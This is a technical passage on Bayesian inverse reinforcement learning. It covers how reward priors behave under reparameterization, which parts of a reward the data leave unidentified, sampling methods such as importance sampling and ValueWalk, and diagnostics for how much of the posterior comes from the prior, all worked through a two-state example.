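Here ∂θ/∂φ is the matrix of derivatives of the old unknowns with respect to the new ones. The absolute value of its determinant, which this section calls the Jacobian, measures how much a small region of φ-values expands when translated into θ-values. The region must have the same probability in both coordinates, so the density of φ is higher where the expansion is greater. *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (2021) applies the rule in this form to a transparent parameterization.

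The prior can change in the new coordinates even when the Jacobian is 1. In Gustafson's regression with measurement error, for example, the Jacobian is 1, and the indirect learning comes from f(θ(φ)), because the other parameters change with the error fraction when φ_I is held fixed.

For rewards, let B be the linear map that turns state values into rewards:

(BV)(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

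The formula from the previous section then becomes r = λ log π + BV. The derivatives of r with respect to V are the entries of B, which are fixed numbers. The derivative of λ log π(a|s) with respect to π(a|s) is λ/π(a|s). V appears in neither, so the Jacobian depends on π but not on V. We can find it by going from rewards to Q-values and then from Q-values to π and V:

Jacobian = λ^(n(k−1)) × det(I − γP_π) / (product of all π(a|s))

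where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions and P_π contains the probabilities of going from each state to each other state under π. In the two-state example, let p₁ be the probability of moving in state 1 and p₂ the probability of staying in state 2. The Jacobian is then

[0.5 + 0.25(p₁ − p₂)] / [p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) use the same determinant, det(I − γP_π), to convert a prior on rewards into a prior on Q-values. Their agent is Boltzmann-rational, so P_π describes the optimal policy and the determinant changes only when the optimal policy does. They found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. In the two-state example, the determinant always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so it can change the relative probability of two rewards by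 at most a factor of three.

Now fix the policy and let V vary. The Jacobian is constant and drops out when we rescale the density to a total of 1:

f(V | π) ∝ f_r(λ log π + BV)

where f_r is the prior density of the rewards. So the conditional prior of V is just the reward prior, restricted to the rewards that produce π. This holds for any reward prior. It also holds for a Boltzmann-rational agent if we replace λ log π(a|s) with −c(s,a), the loss in value from choosing a instead of the best action.

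### The Gaussian case

Suppose the rewards have independent normal priors with means m(s,a) and the same variance σ². Their joint density is proportional to exp(−|r − m|²/2σ²), where |·|² is the sum of squares. Substituting r = λ log π + BV gives an exponent that is quadratic in V, so V is normally distributed for any given policy. Completing the square yields

mean of V given π = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ(m − λ log π)

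covariance of V given π = σ²(BᵀB)⁻¹

The inverse exists because no nonzero set of state values leaves every reward unchanged.

This is the least-squares regression formula with the prior in place of data. Each prior assumption that a reward is probably near m(s,a) acts like a noisy measurement of the values of the current and next states.

In the two-state example, with the rewards in the order (1,stay), (1,move), (2,stay), (2,move), the rows of B are (0.5, 0), (1, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). This gives

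BᵀB = [1.5, −1; −1, 1.5]

(BᵀB)⁻¹ = [1.2, 0.8; 0.8, 1.2]

With all prior means at zero and the observed policy, V(1) has a mean of 1.555 and V(2) a mean of 2.110. Each has a variance of 1.2σ². Their covariance is 0.8σ², which is positive because raising all the rewards together raises both values. In their later method for Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues also state the prior in terms of rewards and infer Q-values. They model the correlations between Q-values explicitly, partly because adding the same number to all Q-values leaves the likelihood unchanged.

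### The two-state posterior with unlimited data

Substituting the distribution of V into r = log π + BV gives the limiting posterior of the rewards. Its mean is (−0.832, 0.277, 0.832, −0.277), the divergence-free reward from the previous section. They agree because the normal density is highest where the sum of squares is smallest, and the divergence-free reward has the smallest sum of squares in its class. The mean doesn't depend on σ.

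The covariance matrix of the rewards is σ² times B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, which is

| | r(1,stay) | r(1,move) | r(2,stay) | r(2,move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(1,stay) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| r(1,move) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| r(2,stay) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| r(2,move) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The diagonal shows that the "stay" rewards keep 30% of their prior variance and the "move" rewards keep 70%. These percentages depend only on B, so an analyst could calculate them before observing any choices, and they would be the same for any policy. Summed over all the rewards, they equal 2, the number of unidentified dimensions.

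In general, the remaining shares of prior variance add up to n across n × k rewards, so they average 1/k. With 18 actions per state, the rewards would lose about 94% of their prior variance on average, although the n state values would still be unidentified. The posterior is narrow because the prior treats the 18 rewards in a state as independent, which gives 18 separate measurements of how rewarding the state is. If the rewards in a state share a common component, such as a penalty for being there, this posterior is far too narrow.

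The rewards are independent in the prior but correlated in the posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found the same in a nine-state grid where each reward had an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The true reward at the goal was 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative values. The goal's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too, since the agent might then have gone to the goal to end the episode and avoid them.

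Suppose the analyst raises the prior mean of both state-2 rewards from 0 to 1, perhaps because state 2 looks pleasant. The posterior mean becomes (−0.532, 0.177, 1.532, 0.823). The predicted policy does not change, but the mean reward for leaving state 2 changes from negative to positive. With σ = 1, the posterior probability that this reward is positive rises from 37% to 84%.

We can trace the change by splitting the new prior mean into two parts:

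(0, 0, 1, 1) = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1) + (0.3, −0.1, 0.7, 1.1)

The first part on the right is an assumption about which policy the agent follows, and the data override it. The second is a shaping term, which the data cannot inform, so it enters the posterior mean unchanged.

### When the two parts are independent

Whether the prior makes the identified and unidentified parts of a reward independent depends on how we describe the unidentified part.

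We can write any reward as r = r' + Bu, where r' is the divergence-free representative and u(s) is how much the shaping term raises the value of state s. Jenner and colleagues proved that r' and Bu are orthogonal. If the entries of r have independent normal priors with equal variances, the projections of r onto orthogonal subspaces are independent. The policy determines r', so u is independent of the policy, and its posterior equals its prior for any data set. In the two-state example with prior means of zero, u(1) and u(2) each have mean 0 and variance 1.2σ², and their covariance is 0.8σ², both before and after we observe data.

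The value function is different, because V = V' + u, where V' is the value function of r' and varies with the policy. Swapping the labels of the two states leaves the example unchanged, so the prior mean of V(2) − V(1) is zero. After unlimited data, the posterior mean is 0.555 and the standard deviation is 0.894σ. The posterior probability that state 2 is more valuable is 73% if σ = 1 and 52% if σ = 10. This learning is indirect, and its strength depends on how large the analyst expects rewards to be.

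The result for u holds when the prior variances are equal. If they differ, we divide each squared reward by its prior variance before adding them up, and the posterior mean is then the divergence-free reward with weights equal to 1/variance. For example, the previous section weighted each reward by how often the agent makes that transition, which is 4% for staying in state 1, 64% for staying in state 2 and 16% for each of the moves. The posterior mean would be the same reward, (−1.331, −0.222, 0.333, −0.776), under a prior in which r(1,stay) had 16 times the variance of r(2,stay) and each move reward had 4 times the variance of r(2,stay). Choosing weights to pick a representative therefore also means making an assumption about which rewards are most likely to be large.

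### What common reward priors assert

With unlimited data, a reward prior matters only in how it distributes probability within the agent's equivalence class. The table gives the results of several priors in the two-state example. All five rewards lead to the observed policy.

| Prior on the rewards | Summary | r(1,stay) | r(1,move) | r(2,stay) | r(2,move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal, mean 0 | Mean | −0.832 | 0.277 | 0.832 | −0.277 |
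| The same, but mean 1 in state 2 | Mean | −0.532 | 0.177 | 1.532 | 0.823 |
| Independent uniform from −3 to 3 | Mean | −0.915 | 0.028 | 0.915 | −0.028 |
| Independent double-exponential, centred on 0 | Mode | −0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 |
| Normal, depending on the state only | Mean | −1.386 | −1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

A **uniform** prior makes all rewards in the class that lie within the bounds equally probable. It has little effect on some rewards and a large effect on others. In the example, the "move" rewards keep 89% of their prior variance and the "stay" rewards keep 41%. The bounds determine how wide the posterior is, even if the analyst chose them only for convenience.

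A **normal** prior favours spreading an explanation over several moderate rewards, because 2² is larger than 1² + 1². A **double-exponential** (or Laplace) prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. It depends on the sum of absolute values, so it gives one reward of 2 and two rewards of 1 equal density. Its conditional mode in the example has two rewards of exactly zero, whatever the scale of the prior. Only the mode has these zeros, because the posterior is continuous and gives zero probability to either "move" reward being exactly zero.

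Ramachandran and Amir proved that an early non-Bayesian algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell returns the posterior mode under a double-exponential prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several other algorithms also return posterior modes. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to a uniform prior, and a version of maximum margin planning to a Gaussian one. So people who use these algorithms are using a prior, even if they never chose one. When the prior is uniform and the likelihood is the same throughout a class, every reward in the class that satisfies the bounds has the same posterior density. The algorithm then returns one of these rewards depending on where its search begins and how it proceeds.

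Choi and Kim's experiments show how much the prior can matter. They divided a 24-by-24 grid into 36 regions, drew a reward for each region from a normal distribution with variance 0.1, and gave the algorithms ten demonstrations of 50 steps. With the same likelihood, the error in the 36 rewards (the square root of the sum of squares) was 4.45 for the posterior mode under a uniform prior and 0.83 under the normal prior that had generated the rewards. The uniform prior's error was larger than the error of about 1.9 from guessing zero for every region. But the policies based on the two estimates were about equally good, with losses of 0.13 and 0.16. With 576 regions, the uniform prior's policy was also worse, with a loss of 1.06 compared with 0.40. The short demonstrations account for some of these differences, since they would leave the rewards uncertain even without undetectable directions.

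Choi and Kim argue for reporting the mode because the posterior mean can be a reward that does not fit the behaviour. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other. They gave each reward a normal prior centred on its true value, with standard deviation 1, and restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. The posterior mean led to the wrong action in one state, while the mode led to the right action everywhere. But the restriction moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54 and leaves the prior's mode at the true values, so the prior already favoured the mode. Choi and Kim report that the mode also did better with a uniform prior.

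Feature-based priors impose the strongest assumptions. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), Bayesian methods often write the reward as a linear combination of a few hand-crafted features. A normal prior on the weights then gives zero probability to every reward outside the span of the features, including most of the agent's equivalence class. In the last row of the table, each state has one feature, and the prior splits the known difference of 2.773 between the weights evenly around zero. The reward for leaving state 2 is now 1.386, because the features make it equal to the reward for staying there.

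Some priors also link the rewards of different states. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir proposed a prior from physics, the Ising model, in which neighbouring states have related rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. One of the prior's two parameters controls how strongly neighbouring rewards depend on each other, and the other favours higher or lower rewards everywhere. Because their rewards depend only on the state, behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to all of them. The second parameter therefore directly expresses a prior preference about that constant.

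### Flat and improper priors

A prior that is flat for one quantity is generally not flat for a nonlinear function of it. The flat priors that analysts often choose to avoid favouring any value of a quantity can therefore favour some values of the function. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) gives an example from macroeconomics in which a quantity is proportional to the cosine of an angle. A uniform distribution for the angle makes extreme values of the quantity more probable than middling ones.

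For the identified part, this usually matters only in small samples. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 chooses between two actions without looking ahead, and an analyst gives each reward a vague normal prior with standard deviation 10. The log-odds of the choice have a standard deviation of 14.1, so the prior puts 84% probability on the agent taking one or the other action more than 95% of the time. If the agent actually chooses both actions often, a few dozen observations would correct this.

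There is no such correction for the unidentified part. Suppose several analysts don't know the temperature λ but are sure that it lies between 0.1 and 10, and their priors make it independent of the policy. In the two-state example, the observed behaviour implies that staying in state 2 forever is worth 2.77λ more than staying in state 1, counting the reward for moving there. The posterior probability that this difference is below 2.77 is 9% if the prior is uniform in λ, 50% if it is uniform in log λ, and 91% if it is uniform in 1/λ. No amount of behaviour data will reduce the disagreement between analysts who use these different priors.

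An analyst who makes λ independent of the rewards, instead of the policy, gets yet another answer. The Jacobian now contains a factor of λ² that does not cancel, because λ is part of φ_N. With a uniform prior for λ from 0 to 10 and a standard normal prior for each reward, integrating out V gives

f(λ | π) ∝ λ² exp(−0.77λ²), for λ between 0 and 10

The mean of λ falls from 5 in the prior to about 1.3 in the posterior. If the prior gives the rewards a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the posterior mean is about 2.6. The estimated temperature therefore reflects only the assumed size of the rewards, although it looks like a measurement of how randomly the agent chooses.

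A linear change of coordinates keeps a flat prior flat. For a given policy, the rewards are a linear function of V plus a constant, so a prior that is flat over the rewards in a class is also flat over the corresponding values of V. If this flat prior has no bounds, however, no proper posterior exists for any amount of data. Ramachandran and Amir suggested such a prior, the improper f(r) = 1, for analysts who do not want to specify a maximum reward. In the new coordinates, this prior equals the Jacobian, which does not depend on V. The likelihood does not depend on V either, so the product of the two is constant in V and its integral over all values of V is infinite.

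*The Bayesian Way* (2025) attributes to Ghosh and colleagues (1998) the general result that the joint posterior is proper if and only if the posterior of the identified part and the conditional prior of the unidentified part are both proper. Very wide bounds on the rewards make the posterior proper, but its width then depends on the bounds. If every reward in the two-state example has a uniform prior from −M to M, then for large M the posterior standard deviation of r(1,move) is about 0.58M, the same as in the prior.

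The policy can still have a proper posterior under the flat prior. If we drop the infinite factor for V, the remaining density for p₁ and p₂ is the Jacobian, which becomes infinite as either probability approaches 0 or 1. Multiplying by the likelihood makes its integral finite once the agent has taken each action in each state. Gelfand and Sahu (1999), in *Identifiability, Improper Priors and Gibbs Sampling for Generalized Linear Models*, showed that samples from an improper posterior can sometimes be used to infer certain unknowns. In this example, the sampled values of V would drift without limit, but the sampled policies could still be useful.

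### Stating the prior on rewards or on the new coordinates

Experts often know more about rewards than about the values of states, which is one reason to state the prior in terms of rewards. Florens and Simoni mention relevant prior information as a standard reason to keep more parameters in a model than the data can identify.

Reward priors are also easier to reuse across environments. V depends on the discount factor and the transitions, so the same prior on V can imply different priors on rewards. In the two-state example, r(1,stay) = log π(stay|1) + (1 − γ)V(1). If V(1) has a standard deviation of 2 for a given policy, then r(1,stay) has a standard deviation of 1 when γ = 0.5 but only 0.2 when γ = 0.9.

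The drawback is that a reward prior can have consequences for the unidentified part that the analyst never considered. Few people who assume independent normal rewards intend to imply that leaving state 2 probably has a negative reward. Gustafson made a similar point about the two diagnostic tests. The prior treated the four error rates as independent for convenience, but carefully eliciting experts' beliefs might have produced positive dependence.

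Stating the prior directly on π and V, or on π and another choice of φ_N, makes the assumption about the unidentified part visible, as in the cholesterol trial. Richardson and colleagues put a Dirichlet prior on the distribution of the observed data in that trial, which simplifies that part of the calculation. For rewards, the analyst could put a Dirichlet prior on the action probabilities in each state, then add the observed counts of each action to the prior weights. According to *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (2024), a good choice of φ_N can also make sampling easier.

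*Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) shows how explicit such a prior can be. Its model has eight unknowns for four observed counts, with normal priors on the unidentified coefficients. The paper reports limits and an equivalent amount of data for each prior. One prior, for example, places a probability between 0.05 and 0.20 with 95% certainty and is as informative as 25 binomial trials.

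However, a prior that looks neutral in the new coordinates can also be a strong claim. If φ_N has a prior mean of zero and is independent of the policy, the posterior mean of the reward is a canonical representative, and the choice of φ_N determines which one. Choosing V gives the log-policy, in which every reward is negative. An agent with zero reward everywhere would still have V = 1.386 in both states from the entropy bonus, so a prior mean of zero for V assumes rewards negative enough to cancel that bonus. Choosing the two "stay" rewards gives the anchor solution, and choosing u gives the divergence-free reward. The analyst therefore needs a reason to believe that the chosen quantities are independent of the policy and centred on zero.

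Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, propose a prior on how close to optimal the agent's policy is, which they consider more natural to specify. If we measure this by the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, shaping changes both returns by the same amount. The prior therefore gives no information about where a reward lies in its shaping class, and the analyst would still need a prior for V.

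A reasonable compromise is to choose φ_N from the rewards that experts know most about and give those rewards a prior with some uncertainty, instead of fixing them. Gustafson calls this a "soft" contraction of the model. In the two-state example, suppose an expert believes that staying earns about zero in each state, give or take 0.5, whatever the agent's policy. With unlimited data, the rewards for moving are

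r(1,move) = 2.773 + 2r(1,stay) − r(2,stay)

r(2,move) = −2.773 − r(1,stay) + 2r(2,stay)

If the expert's errors about the two states are independent, each "move" reward has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.12. An economist who fixed the "stay" rewards at exactly zero would report 2.773 and −2.773 with no uncertainty.

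## Computing the posterior and checking which parts are prior

With normal priors and unlimited data, a few lines of algebra give the posterior in the two-state example. With limited data or other priors, analysts usually have to sample from the posterior by computer. Undetectable reward changes make this sampling slow, but transparent coordinates can speed it up.

### Why samplers move slowly along a ridge

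The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible parameter values and spends time near each in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version, random-walk Metropolis, repeatedly proposes a random step. It accepts any step to a more probable value, and accepts a step to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the current one.

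If the data determine some directions in parameter space but not others, the posterior forms a ridge. Suppose the ridge is about 1 long and ε wide. A random-walk Metropolis sampler rejects almost all steps much longer than ε because they leave the ridge. Steps of about ε are often accepted, but the sampler needs about 1/ε² of them to travel the ridge's length. Beskos, Roberts and colleagues (2015) derive this rate in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithm on Ridged Densities* and mention unidentified parameters as one source of such ridges. With n observations, the ridge's width is normally proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data requires about a hundred times as many steps.

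Beskos and colleagues show that the usual advice, to adjust the step size until the sampler accepts a moderate share of its proposals, can be a mistake. When the data fix only one direction, long steps explore faster, even though the sampler rejects nearly all of them. Short steps are better if the data fix three or more directions.

A straight ridge is easy to handle, because the analyst can use long steps along it and short steps across it. For a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature and known transitions, the ridges are straight, like the equivalence classes. Curved ridges are harder, because the right direction for a long step changes along the ridge.

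Slow sampling does not prove that a parameter is unidentified. In Andrew Gelman's 2014 blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, Ben Goodrich lists other features that cause sampling trouble even when the posterior is proper, including multiple peaks and discontinuities.

### Importance sampling in transparent coordinates

Lee and Gustafson (2024), in *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models*, test a method that avoids the ridge. It needs a second prior, chosen only because it makes the calculation easy. The steps are:

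1. Draw many values of φ_I from its posterior under the convenient prior.
2. For each one, draw φ_N from the convenient prior's conditional distribution given φ_I.
3. Give each pair a weight equal to its density under the analyst's real prior divided by its density under the convenient one.
4. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights.
5. Convert the resampled pairs back to the original parameters.

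Both posteriors contain the same likelihood, so it cancels in the weights and leaves only the ratio of the priors. If the analyst stated the real prior in the original parameters, its density in the new parameters includes the Jacobian.

Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is 1/Σw² when the weights w add up to 1. It equals the number of draws when the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight.

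The main test was a regression with yes-or-no variables in which some outcomes were missing, possibly for reasons related to the outcomes. Lee and Gustafson compared their method with JAGS, a standard program that updates the parameters in turn. Each method produced 45,000 draws. With three observations, JAGS took 4 seconds and their method took 68. With 10,000 observations, JAGS took 7,292 seconds and their method took 67, and the effective sample size from JAGS for the main coefficient fell to 770. Some of the extra time JAGS took came from also drawing a value for every missing outcome at every step, which is unrelated to ridges.

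The importance sampler's effective sample size levelled off at about 25,000 once there were 1,000 observations. We would expect this, because more data narrow the range of φ_I but not of φ_N, so any unevenness in the weights that comes from φ_N remains.

The method did worse as the number of parameters grew. With 3,000 observations, going from one explanatory variable to five raised the number of parameters from 7 to 127, and the effective sample size fell from about 30,000 to almost zero. Small losses from each parameter can compound to produce such a drop. If each parameter removed 5% of the remaining effective sample, 7 parameters would leave 70% of the original and 127 would leave 0.15%.

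Lee and Gustafson also tried a model of counts for which they could not find an exact transparent parameterization, so they used an approximate one. When they ran JAGS in the approximate coordinates with the correct likelihood, the effective sample size rose for samples above 2,000, but the computation took nearly twice as long. Importance sampling was faster but failed, with an effective sample size usually near 1. It relied on an approximate likelihood that no longer cancelled, and a few draws received nearly all the weight. *Statistical models that are known or suspected to be partially identified* (Lee, 2025) continued this work with a diagnostic for doubtful cases and an R package.

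### The same steps for rewards

The algorithm also applies directly to a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature. (This adaptation is worked out here, not taken from a source.) With a uniform prior on the action probabilities in each state, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, and the analyst can draw policies from it independently, without a Markov chain. If the rewards have independent normal priors, V is normally distributed for any given policy, with the mean and covariance from the previous section. The analyst then draws V and computes the reward as r = λ log π + BV, without having to solve the decision problem at any step.

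Because V comes from its exact conditional prior, the weight depends only on the policy. With prior means of zero it is proportional to

Jacobian × exp(−|r'|²/2σ²)

where r' is the divergence-free reward for that policy. As data accumulate, the sampled policies become more alike and so do their weights. In the two-state example with σ = 1, the effective sample size is already above 95% of the number of draws after 25 choices in each state, 80% of them for the better action. A prior that expected much smaller rewards than the choices imply would make the weights far less even. So would a large number of states that the agent seldom visits. The analyst could then use a Markov chain to sample the policies, which have no ridge, and still draw V directly.

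Hard limits on the rewards make V harder to draw, because discarding the draws that break a limit may leave almost none. Macroeconomists have the same problem with structural vector autoregressions, which model how shocks spread through an economy. The data determine some parameters, and the rest form a rotation matrix that must satisfy restrictions such as "a rise in oil supply lowers the price". *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (Read and Zhu, 2026) describes one such model in which only 16 of 5 million draws satisfied the restrictions. The paper's sampler first applies a smooth penalty for breaking a restriction, which guides it towards the permitted values, and then reweights the draws to impose the restrictions exactly. In an oil-market application, it produced about 30 times as many effective draws per hour.

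### Samplers that work with Q-values

Existing samplers for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already use part of this idea. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original method, proposes a new reward at each step and has to find the optimal Q-values for it before computing the likelihood. ValueWalk, from Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, proposes Q-values instead. It computes the likelihood directly from them and applies the Bellman equation once to get the reward needed for the prior.

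In a grid with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effective sample and ValueWalk took 0.77. ValueWalk also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves. Adding Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to PolicyWalk reduced its time per effective sample to 18 seconds, so the change to Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24.

However, Q-values are not transparent coordinates. Adding the same number to every Q-value in one state leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged, so each state still has one flat direction. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, one more step would separate the two parts, by putting the differences between each action's Q-value and the best one in that state into φ_I, and the best Q-value in each state, V(s), into φ_N.

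For larger problems, Bajgar and colleagues fit an approximate distribution over Q-values instead of sampling from the exact posterior. In 100 random grids, their 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for the earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar. The true rewards came from a normal distribution, so these figures measure the computation's accuracy, not whether a normal prior suits real rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found Chan and van der Schaar's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

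Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, use something close to φ_I for a different purpose. Their method searches for rewards that fit the data well while evaluating as few as possible, since each evaluation requires finding an optimal policy. To predict how well an untried reward will fit, it compares that reward with those already tried. Ordinary distance is a poor guide, because two very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The method therefore describes each reward by the number

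exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ'))]

where τ is an expert trajectory, R(τ) is its return, and the sum runs over random trajectories τ' with the same starting state and length. The shaping term for the starting state is therefore the same for all of them and cancels.

The final-state term is negligible only in long trajectories. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, 61% of the potential at the final state remains. This term also cancels if all the trajectories end in the same state. The search finds several rewards that fit the data, but Balakrishnan and colleagues model uncertainty about the likelihood and put no prior on the rewards, so their results cannot give the probability of each reward within an equivalence class.

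### Checking what the data changed

The simplest check is to compare the prior and posterior variance of each quantity as data accumulate. The table does this for the two-state example, with independent normal priors (mean 0, σ = 1) and an agent that takes the better action 80% of the time. The figures for limited data are large-sample approximations. As before, b is r(1,move) − r(1,stay) − r(2,stay) + r(2,move), and u(1) is the amount by which shaping raises the value of state 1.

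| Quantity | Prior variance | 100 choices per state | 10,000 choices per state | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (identified) | 4 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0 |
| r(1,stay) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| u(1) (unidentified) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The variance of r(1,stay) has fallen by two-thirds after 100 choices, but the last two columns show that further data would not remove the rest. An analyst who looked only at the result after 100 choices could miss this.

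Indirect learning can also make an unidentified quantity look identified. In the previous section, the mean of the unknown temperature fell from 5 to 1.3 only because of the prior on the size of rewards. Comparing the posterior of φ_N with its prior at the same value of φ_I avoids this mistake. The two should be identical, so the comparison also tests the sampler. In the example, u should keep its prior distribution whatever the data are. If the sampled values of u vary less than they would under the prior, the sampler has not explored the whole ridge.

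A quantity may be identified even if its posterior has hardly changed from the prior, because the agent may have visited the relevant state only a few times. Goodrich asked Gelman how to distinguish a parameter that this particular sample carries no information about from one that no sample could inform. Lee and Gustafson could not tell at first which case applied to their model of counts. With 100 observations the posterior looked like that of a partially identified model, but with 10,000 it was narrow, which suggests that the data do identify the parameters, though weakly. Simulating a much larger data set from the fitted model can help distinguish the two cases.

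Approximate computation can produce either mistake. Chan and van der Schaar's method uses a tunable weight to tie the rewards to the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues found that the posterior returns to the prior if this weight is too low and shrinks towards a single point if it is too high.

Another check is to change the prior slightly and recompute the posterior. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) proposes raising either the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1. Doing this to the likelihood imitates having slightly more or less data. The paper warns that a result can pass this test and still be sensitive to other changes. In the two-state example, raising a normal prior with mean zero to a power changes only σ, and with unlimited data the posterior means of the rewards do not depend on σ. The test would therefore detect that the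 posterior standard deviations depend on the prior but miss that the means do too, as we saw when the prior mean for state 2 changed. A better test is to change the conditional prior of φ_N directly, in the directions where experts might disagree.

Gelman suggests treating identification as a matter of degree, measured by how far the posterior is from the prior. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, uses the fall in entropy from prior to posterior, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The fall depends on the prior's entropy, so adding prior knowledge can narrow the posterior while reducing the measured information.

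The measured information gain also depends on whether we measure rewards separately or together. With unlimited data in the example, the entropy of each "stay" reward falls by only 0.60 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and that of each "move" reward by 0.18. The entropy of all four together falls without limit, because the data fix two combinations of them exactly. Cademartori similarly warns about judging a model from one parameter at a time. In transparent coordinates, the data provide information about the reward only through φ_I. Averaged over possible data sets, the information gained about φ_N can't exceed the amount that φ_I and φ_N already share in the prior, so an analyst can compute an upper limit on this indirect learning before collecting data.

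### Large models without an exact split

When a model is too large or complicated for an exact split, an analyst can compare the curvature of the likelihood with that of the prior. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood and Γ the prior covariance matrix. For a direction v in parameter space, the ratio

μ = vᵀHv / vᵀΓ⁻¹v

measures how strongly the data constrain that direction relative to the prior. Solving Hv = μΓ⁻¹v gives a full set of directions, ordered by μ. In each of them, the posterior variance is approximately the prior variance divided by 1 + μ.

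*Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this comparison in mechanics and explains what different thresholds mean. A threshold of μ ≥ 1 keeps the directions whose variance falls to half or less, and μ ≥ 3 keeps those whose variance falls to a quarter or less. *Dimension-independent likelihood-informed MCMC* (2014) uses the same comparison to design a sampler.

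In the two-state example with σ = 1, the four values of μ are about 48, 26, 0 and 0 after 100 choices in each state. The two zeros belong to the shaping directions. After one choice in each state, the expected values are about 0.48, 0.26, 0 and 0, so a threshold of 1 would classify all four directions as prior-driven. A small but nonzero μ therefore means only that the present data are weak. A direction is unidentified if its μ is exactly zero at every parameter value and for any amount of data.

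The curvature generally depends on where the analyst measures it. *Scalable posterior approximations for large-scale Bayesian inverse problems* (2015) averages it over the posterior, and *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations* (2022) evaluates it at each posterior sample. When a neural network represents the reward function, some changes to the network's weights do not alter the reward. These changes also have μ = 0, so the analyst should check whether each flat direction changes the reward before calling it an undetectable reward change.

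### Reports that show the prior's contribution

Plotting results against φ_N, as in the cholesterol trial, lets readers supply their own assumptions. In the two-state example, the two "stay" rewards can serve as φ_N, and the formula at the end of the previous section gives the reward for leaving state 2. With 100 choices per state, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.36. The estimate is −2.77 if staying earns nothing in either state, and 0.23 if staying earns nothing in state 1 but 1.5 in state 2. Such plots work well when φ_N has one or two dimensions, but φ_N has hundreds of dimensions in a problem with hundreds of states.

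Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa developed an alternative that keeps the prior for φ_I but considers every possible conditional prior for φ_N. For each sampled value of φ_I, the analyst finds the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest that are compatible with it. Every posterior median that a conditional prior could give lies between the median of the lowest values and the median of the highest values. A robust credible interval has at least the stated probability under all of those priors. According to *SVARs with breaks* (2024), the corresponding range of posterior means converges to the smallest interval containing the identification region.

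Suppose every reward in the two-state example must lie between −3 and 3, and the data are unlimited. As before, a is r(1,move) − 2r(1,stay) + r(2,stay).

| Quantity | Posterior mean under a uniform prior | Range of means under all conditional priors |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| r(1,stay) | −0.92 | −3 to 1.61 |
| r(2,move) | −0.03 | −3 to 3 |

The data are consistent with every value of r(2,move) within the limits, so the uniform prior's mean of −0.03 is not evidence that leaving state 2 gives almost no reward.

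Finding these ranges in economic models often takes many draws. Read and Zhu cite a theoretical result under which more than 20,000 draws of the unidentified part are needed for each value of φ_I. Too few draws would miss the extremes and make the conclusions look less dependent on the prior than they are. For a soft-optimal agent with known temperature and transitions, the rewards are linear in V once the policy is fixed, so linear programming can find the limits exactly.

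In their oil-market model, Read and Zhu found that the conditional prior had little influence on the estimated effects of supply shocks. It mattered more for some effects of demand shocks, but even there the robust intervals generally excluded zero whenever the ordinary ones did. That model had many restrictions. If we put no limits on the rewards in the two-state example, the range for each reward is infinite, and the robust report is informative only about identified combinations such as a and b.

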